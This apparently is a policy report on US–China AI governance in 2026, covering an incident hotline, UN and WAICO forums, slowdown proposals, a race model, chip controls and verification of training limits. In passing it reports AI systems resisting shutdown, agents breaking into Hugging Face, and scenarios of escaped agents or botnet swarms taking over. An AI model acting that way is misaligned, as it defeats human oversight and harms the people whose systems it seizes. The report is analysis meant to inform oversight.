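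Analysts disagree about whether trust has to come before practical cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the New York meeting was a success because both sides committed to continue, but that substance would come only after they built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the incident channel doesn't need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He called for named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, and said the channel could become the first US–China mechanism for managing AI crises.

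Washington and Moscow were enemies when they built their hotline, which supports Sun's view. Harjani agrees that the US–China channel would be easy to establish but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively, and the history of American calls to Beijing supports that doubt. The two governments could reduce this problem by giving the work to technical staff who exchange routine messages every week. A duty officer can confirm receipt of a message without making the political statement that a president makes by picking up the phone.

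Observers also disagree about how far cooperation can go. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a broad agreement to slow AI unlikely but thinks narrower cooperation on the worst dangers is possible. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes forceful joint action very difficult. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability between the two countries more durable than personal diplomacy between the presidents would.

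Wang's argument depends on preparation by both governments. The channel could outlast Trump's friendship with Xi if officials in both countries knew whom to contact and had practised exchanging warnings. As of mid-November, though, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. They could use the meeting to name the two offices that would staff the channel and order a first test message, which would not require a treaty or the disclosure of any secrets.

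## The United Nations, China's proposed AI organisation and other multilateral forums

The US–China incident channel includes no other countries. If an escaped AI agent rented servers in Singapore, the Singaporean government would have to rely on Washington or Beijing choosing to tell it. Several wider forums also deal with AI risk, but as of early December 2026 none of them required developers to do anything about loss of control.

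| Forum | Members | Notable absences | Legal force | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, most developing countries | None | A possible source of catastrophic harm |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | The United States voted against the appointments | None | No scientific guarantee that humans will keep control |
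| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None | None | Human oversight on the agenda, no limits agreed |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | United States, EU, Britain, Japan, India | A treaty, apparently not yet in force | General aim of addressing AI risks together |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | None | Alerts about serious incidents, no common limits |
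| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | The G20, if its members agree | Nobody has signed yet | Undecided | Humans must always keep control |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | No leading military power | Undecided | Weapons only |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, in the most capable models. They were worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and problems of control. They also agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international". But the declaration left each government free to choose its own policies and set no limit on what developers could build.

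At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named deception and unapproved self-replication as ways a model might evade human oversight, and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign the statement.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement that dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and jobs. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the delegates against too much regulation.

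More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It was general enough for almost any country to accept and relied on voluntary projects. The head of the American delegation said at the summit that Washington rejected global governance of AI. The summits regained both countries' support with weaker demands than those sought in Seoul, after Bletchley. A more lasting success of the series is the International AI Safety Report, which still gives governments a common account of the evidence.

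### The UN's scientists and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence but have no regulatory role, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in the Assembly for the appointments, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

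Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its first findings in July as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). Rudaw reported that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

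The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought they would politicise the evidence. This is a sensible way to keep the trust of governments that disagree about much else. Yet the panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Such a body can help bring about international agreements, but this may take years. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later, but they didn't adopt binding limits on emissions until 1997.

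The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

The result was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, not an agreement between governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which the chairs saw views converging, beginning with AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. This reflects what governments had asked for in the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most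 other groups put safety first.

Military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Secretary-General António Guterres raised it anyway in his opening speech, calling for worldwide controls and warning about "killer robots", as UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the Assembly has authorised no sessions after that, while the panel has a three-year term. A government that dislikes the process may therefore only need to wait for it to end.

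### China's proposals before WAICO

China had asked for a UN-centred system before either of these bodies existed. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported talks at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It also called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing the technology, a clear reference to American export controls. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

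Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to work on "robust rules" under the UN. The July 2025 action plan was more practical, but Concordia AI found it unclear how anyone would carry it out.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the conference where the plan was released. In 2023 China had spoken of setting up an institution through the UN to govern AI. The organisation it later built, WAICO, is outside the UN, has its headquarters in Shanghai, and is mainly for cooperation.

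### Does WAICO exist yet?

WAICO exists politically but probably not yet legally. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Chinese officials have since spoken as if the organisation already existed. But the agreement only enters into force once three countries have ratified it, as the law professor Magliveras (2026) explains. China became the first to ratify it in early November, Xinhua reported on the 9th. Unless two others have done so without publicity, the agreement is not yet in force.

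By then it had 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 that had signed by early August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Vietnam and Iran. Serbia, Belarus and Georgia also signed, but no EU member did, nor did the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. The 37 countries have roughly 40 percent of the world's population, less than the "nearly half" in a Chinese estimate that SESEC quotes. More than two-fifths of the people in these countries live in China.

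Any state may apply to join WAICO, whatever its policies on AI safety, and the members' council decides whether to admit it. The United States could therefore join in principle. China is the only member that trains models near the frontier, so even a strict WAICO rule on frontier models would for now apply mainly to Chinese companies.

### Safety and access in the WAICO agreement

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes. Three are to develop AI for everyone, cooperate in an open and fair environment, and narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it. The fourth is to address risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

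WAICO's provisions on access to AI are more concrete than those on governance. It will match members that need AI services with those that can supply them, help build capacity and encourage open-source development. On governance, it will coordinate rules and technical standards and share good practice. Its functions do not include testing models, inspecting laboratories or penalising a member that lets a dangerous system escape, and it covers only civilian AI.

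WAICO could still produce rules later, and Magliveras thinks it might adopt binding principles without another treaty. The council normally decides by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 founding members ratified, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. With only three members, two could meet, and both would have to agree. A member that disliked a decision could leave with a year's notice.

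The agreement's promise of open-source cooperation would help poorer countries, which can run and adapt an open-weight model without paying an American company. But the agreement does not require such models to be tested for catastrophic risk before release, and no one can take them back afterwards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), sees an opportunity for WAICO to encourage stricter testing of Chinese models, which fail some safety tests more often than Western ones. Stricter testing would benefit every country that uses Chinese models.

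### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), covers four points: openness and growth, security, respect for different civilisations, and global governance.

On security, Xi said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" that always remains under human control, and near the end he returned to the danger of losing that control. He also opposed stretching national security too far and putting one country's security above others'. Beijing often uses such language against American chip restrictions, so the passage on safety was also partly about access to technology.

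Xi's numerical commitments all concerned development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, and let 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings. It will also open cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. Xi announced no comparable commitments on safety, such as a number of joint tests or a date for a shared incident procedure.

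An analyst at the conference told Fortune (2026) that the speech presented China as a reliable partner for the developing world. That was its main purpose, but the speech also raised the risk of losing control of AI to an audience from more than 100 countries, many of which had shown more interest in getting AI than in restraining it.

### The moves of November 2026

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). That phrase seems to let companies decide for themselves when a test is needed, and the Call has no deadlines. Its advantage over most diplomatic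 texts is that some of the companies building frontier models signed it.

Two weeks later Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No country has to meet his deadline. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to press for it.

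On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue through a smaller forum, the G20, when it chairs the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the prime minister's office, describes the plan, which would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so the Compact could reach governments that the Paris Call did not. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI. Britain also has no general AI law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Other governments may ask why they should accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on its own companies.

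The Geneva decision of 21 November came closest to lawmaking. After 13 years of discussion, the parties to the convention on inhumane weapons agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the text will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Neither left the talks, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so either could block the result.

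In a 2022 working paper for these talks, China listed five features of the weapons that states should prohibit. They are lethal, act without any human control during their whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The inability to be stopped and the unexpected learning are close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. But if a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want to build.

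A weapons treaty would not cover civilian AI models, while WAICO and the UN Dialogue exclude military ones. This division suits the technology poorly because a company and an army can use the same general-purpose model, which could cause a catastrophe in either setting.

### Everyone, or only the states that build it?

China and many developing countries want every state to have a say in AI governance, with the UN at the centre. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The best argument for this is partly moral, because a runaway system could harm countries that had no part in building it. It is also practical, because the system could run undetected on servers in any of those countries. Their governments are more likely to help find the servers, or to turn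 away a developer trying to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, if they helped write the rules and get something in return. Several participants in a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues saw the Geneva Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance.

Critics reply that a rule every country can accept may not restrain any of them. The Biological Weapons Convention supports their argument. Nearly every country has joined it since 1975, but it still has no inspectorate, and negotiations to create a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. AI also changes much faster than biological weapons did, so a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would probably come too late.

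Some commentators are also suspicious of China's motives. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO can be useful to Beijing without replacing existing bodies. It can train officials, set standards and build networks until China's state-centred approach to the internet and AI seems normal, and its members can then promote that approach elsewhere. Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure that members adopt than through documents. Some of the experts who met with Tanner and colleagues saw WAICO as mostly for show.

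These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't make the safety work worthless. A country can seek influence by offering something useful, as the United States did when it helped found much of the post-war order. WAICO should be judged by whether it ever asks China for something inconvenient, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests on Chinese models. Nothing in its first months suggests that it will. The United States is also in a weak position to complain that China is writing the rules when the United States itself rejects global rules.

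Others would start with the few states that can build frontier AI. Their best evidence comes from the UN panel's own figures. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. These two governments could therefore restrain most of the dangerous development without waiting for the other 191 UN members. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. After wider talks had gone on for years and stalled, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in under two weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and more than 100 countries later joined.

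France and China did not join, however, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Outsiders could undermine an AI agreement much sooner, because distillation and open-weight releases spread abilities to people who could never afford a frontier training run. The existing small groups also leave out China, one of the two governments that matter most. The G7 discussed sharing information about AI incidents at its June summit. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories, deals with supply chains for chips and minerals, and its members have promised nothing about loss of control. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that smaller states would rather not choose between the two.

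The small-group approach is more convincing for setting the first limits, since no UN vote can stop a training run that Washington or Beijing wants to continue. Wider membership becomes necessary soon afterwards to close off havens and trace escaped systems. The experts who met with Tanner and colleagues also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. One compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions. The UN could start modestly by giving every country a contact point for AI incidents and connecting those contacts to the US–China channel.

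## Calls for a joint slowdown and the suspicion they met

WAICO, the UN's Global Dialogue and the Paris Call do not limit how quickly developers can build more powerful models. Between July and November 2026, some of the people who build those models in the United States asked for such limits and accepted that the limits would eventually have to include China. Chinese officials and state media mostly responded with hostility, and President Trump refused to slow down.

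### What the Americans proposed

The first call came from employees. In late July, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed a short petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI helps to build better AI. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted a way to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The effort would therefore achieve little without China, although their request does not name it.

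Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

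His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

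Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in "grave danger". He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), he expected these measures to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

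In November, Amodei outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". By early December he was willing to consider a temporary halt if the other major powers joined, though he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He preferred broader measures to slow AI worldwide, including chip export controls, although these mainly slow the countries that can't buy the chips.

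### The reaction in China

The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering. Both responses came within two days of the essay's publication, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

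Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, made a more substantive criticism. He told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and measures to hold China back. Amodei could reply that the United States' lead would allow it to slow down safely. But he offered China nothing in return for falling further behind, so a Chinese negotiator would be unlikely to see his proposal as an invitation to cooperate.

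Others suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the companies calling for restraint were still buying computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. This conduct doesn't prove that the companies' fears are false, because a company that believes it can't safely stop alone would act the same way until its competitors agreed to stop too.

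China also has scholars who favour restraint, including Xue and Zeng Yi. Even the critics in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) wanted the major economies to coordinate more closely. They seem to have objected less to restraint itself than to a version in which China would give up more.

The same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning about AI in the CAC's journal. Chen, whose ministry runs intelligence and the secret police, listed six risks, beginning with the threat to China's political system. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

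China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly, so he might support stricter rules at home. But a security minister who mainly fears American models also has a reason to want stronger Chinese ones, and Cowhig observes that China still plans to advance on every AI front. Rao (2026) reports that Beijing has issued warnings about AI but rejected US calls to slow its development.

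### Washington's fear of losing the lead

Trump ruled out slowing the AI race in mid-September, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi edition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but also stressed staying ahead of China. Qi's Chinese experts concluded that Washington's supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the goal of containing China.

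The fear that ordinary safety rules would make the US lose its lead is probably exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". The US government has also accepted some delay. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities.

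If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, the United States would lose its lead by delaying alone for a year or two. This is why Amodei combines the slowdown with chip controls.

### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that officials originally expected models to keep improving as developers used more computing power, so whoever controlled the best chips would have a growing advantage.

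Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of these chips. Linked data centres count as one. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless they go to American companies that qualify for an exemption.

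The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore leads both the AI talks with China and a department that wrote the chip rule. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

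Americans, for their part, object to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were using it without permission to close the gap quickly (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). The release of Kimi K3 that month intensified the argument, and *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) calls the practice freeriding. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

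The Chinese officials who defended distillation in the July talks are right that developers use it widely and that it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

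If the American official is right, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. They could catch up but would find it harder to pull ahead. The argument that China would overtake the United States during such a slowdown is therefore weaker the more China depends on copying.

### Two countries and one race

A simple game shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. Each chooses to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face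 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the American companies.

Suppose that racing also has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by *D*, and that *q* is the same whether one country races or both do. The expected payoff from racing against a country that restrains itself is then 4 − *qD*, which is less than 3 when *qD* exceeds 1. If *D* is 10, this happens when *q* exceeds 10 percent. The last column of the table uses a *q* of 20 percent.

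| Choices | No risk of disaster | 20% risk of a disaster that costs each side 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

With this risk, a country that expects the other to restrain itself should do the same, because 3 is better than 2. But a country that expects the other to race should also race, because −1 is better than −2. The danger is the same either way, and racing at least keeps it from falling behind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so if both countries are racing, neither can reach the better outcome by changing course alone.

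Each country therefore needs some assurance that the other will restrain itself. If *p* is the probability that it will, restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1/(*qD*). When the risk of disaster is 20 percent, a country needs to be more than 50 percent confident in the other's restraint. That threshold rises to about 83 percent when the risk is 12 percent, and falls to 20 percent when the risk is 50 percent. The game supports Max Tegmark's argument about Reagan and Gorbachev, that rivals who fear the same catastrophe can cooperate without much trust.

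The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each country that races instead has its own independent chance *q* of causing the disaster, and *D* is still 10, a country does better to hold back even when the other races, provided *q* is between about 11 and 89 percent. In that range, dropping out makes the disaster noticeably less likely. Many people who say there is no point in stopping if China continues assume, often without saying so, that American restraint would hardly reduce the risk.

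### What the game leaves out

Companies build most frontier models, and those in the United States and China compete with domestic rivals as well as with each other. A government that promised restraint would therefore need the power to impose it on them. Other states could also host data centres for a company that wanted to escape the limits. Voters matter too, at least in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

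The United States and China don't start from equal positions either. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that restrains both countries. LawAI suggests that the two countries run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that both get the most powerful systems at the same time and neither comes first. But the two governments can't yet agree on what counts as an AI incident, so a shared laboratory is a long way off.

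Washington and Beijing may also disagree about *q*. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 5 percent and Beijing at 30. With *D* at 10, Washington would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. Beijing would expect this and race as well, despite its greater fear. Better assurance about China's behaviour would not change Washington's choice, but convincing evidence of the danger might.

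Finally, the game has only one round, while real governments can slow down a little, see what the other side does, and respond. Repeated rounds make cooperation easier, unless one country expects to win so decisively that there will be no later rounds. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* identifies the central disagreement over AI that builds its own successors as whether it will give the leader a decisive advantage or have only gradual effects.

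### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of the controls argue that a country can only risk slowing down if it has a lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck, basically nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. In the game, the United States gets a payoff of 0 if it restrains itself alone, and a large lead raises that payoff. If it rose above 1 and Washington took the risk of disaster seriously enough, the United States could slow down regardless of what China did. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in a negotiation, and China has few reasons to bargain over the pace of development if it can buy all the chips it wants.

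Opponents expect the controls to drive China to make its own chips, leaving the United States with less influence later. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, has argued that China should stay dependent on American computing power. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, and its estimates show how much depends on whether China succeeds in making its own chips.

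| US policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | If it expands strongly |
|---|---|---|
| China may rent American computing power through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would leave the United States further ahead whether or not China's chip industry did well, but if it did, the difference in 2030 would be modest. The larger effect would come earlier, with an estimated 12-fold US advantage in 2027 instead of 6-fold. This argument for strict controls will be more persuasive to a government that expects the most dangerous years to come soon than to one that expects a long competition.

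The opponents' better argument is that China may see the controls as aggressive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself because another's defensive measures look aggressive. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes a conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan. In the game, mutual restraint might be worth only 1.5 to China instead of 3 if a joint slowdown also fixed it in second place. China would then restrain itself only if the risk of disaster exceeded 25 percent. But the controls would also reduce what China could gain by racing alone, so their overall effect on its choice is uncertain.

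The two governments kept talking after the November rule, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead. But China would give up much more by slowing down than by talking, and so far the US government has not said which controls it would relax in return.

The controls would be more useful for a deal if the United States were willing to negotiate part of them. Remote access to chips is a good candidate, because Washington can cut it off quickly but can't take back chips that China has already bought. It could, for example, let Chinese companies rent more computing power if they accepted evaluators like those at Anthropic, and lower the limit again if they broke the agreement. American companies would have to accept the same evaluators, and each government would need a way to tell whether the other's developers were hiding a training run.

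## How states could check a limit on dangerous AI

If China and the United States agreed to limit the models their companies may train, each would want evidence that the other was complying, since a country that held back while its rival cheated could fall far behind. Most proposals for verification concentrate on chips, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips that come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity. Algorithms and finished models are easier to hide, since an algorithm can't be seen from outside a building and a finished model fits on a portable drive.

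*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates which agreements states could verify. By its estimate, states could already check a project in which they pool chips or money. They could not yet check rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they would have limited prospects of verifying agreements on AI weapons, so the promise about military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would probably be hard to check.

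*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that declared chips are used as their owner claims and checking that nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips missing from declared sites | A country's total computing power and where it is | Feasible for new chips, patchy for those already sold |
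| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Little from satellites; grid records also reveal other industry | Available now, weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Inspections | Extra chips, tampering, machines that should be off | Layout, equipment and security systems | Long practice in arms control, little with AI |
| Training records | False claims about a training run | Code and data, unless a sealed facility does the checking | Early research |
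| Hardware that reports its own use | Forbidden work on known chips | Very little if it works, whole models if it leaks | Some chip features exist; other devices are at the pilot stage |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the informant knows | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and how they are being used.

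Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

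An honest inventory of chips could be awkward for China, because listing smuggled American chips would expose their suppliers. An agreement might need an amnesty for past smuggling, which the US government would dislike. The agreement would also have to cover chips made in China, which don't appear in American export records.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the two countries ban training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and one of them secretly starts such a run. Each of its chips delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes

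10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. A site with 30,000 chips would finish in about 96 days.

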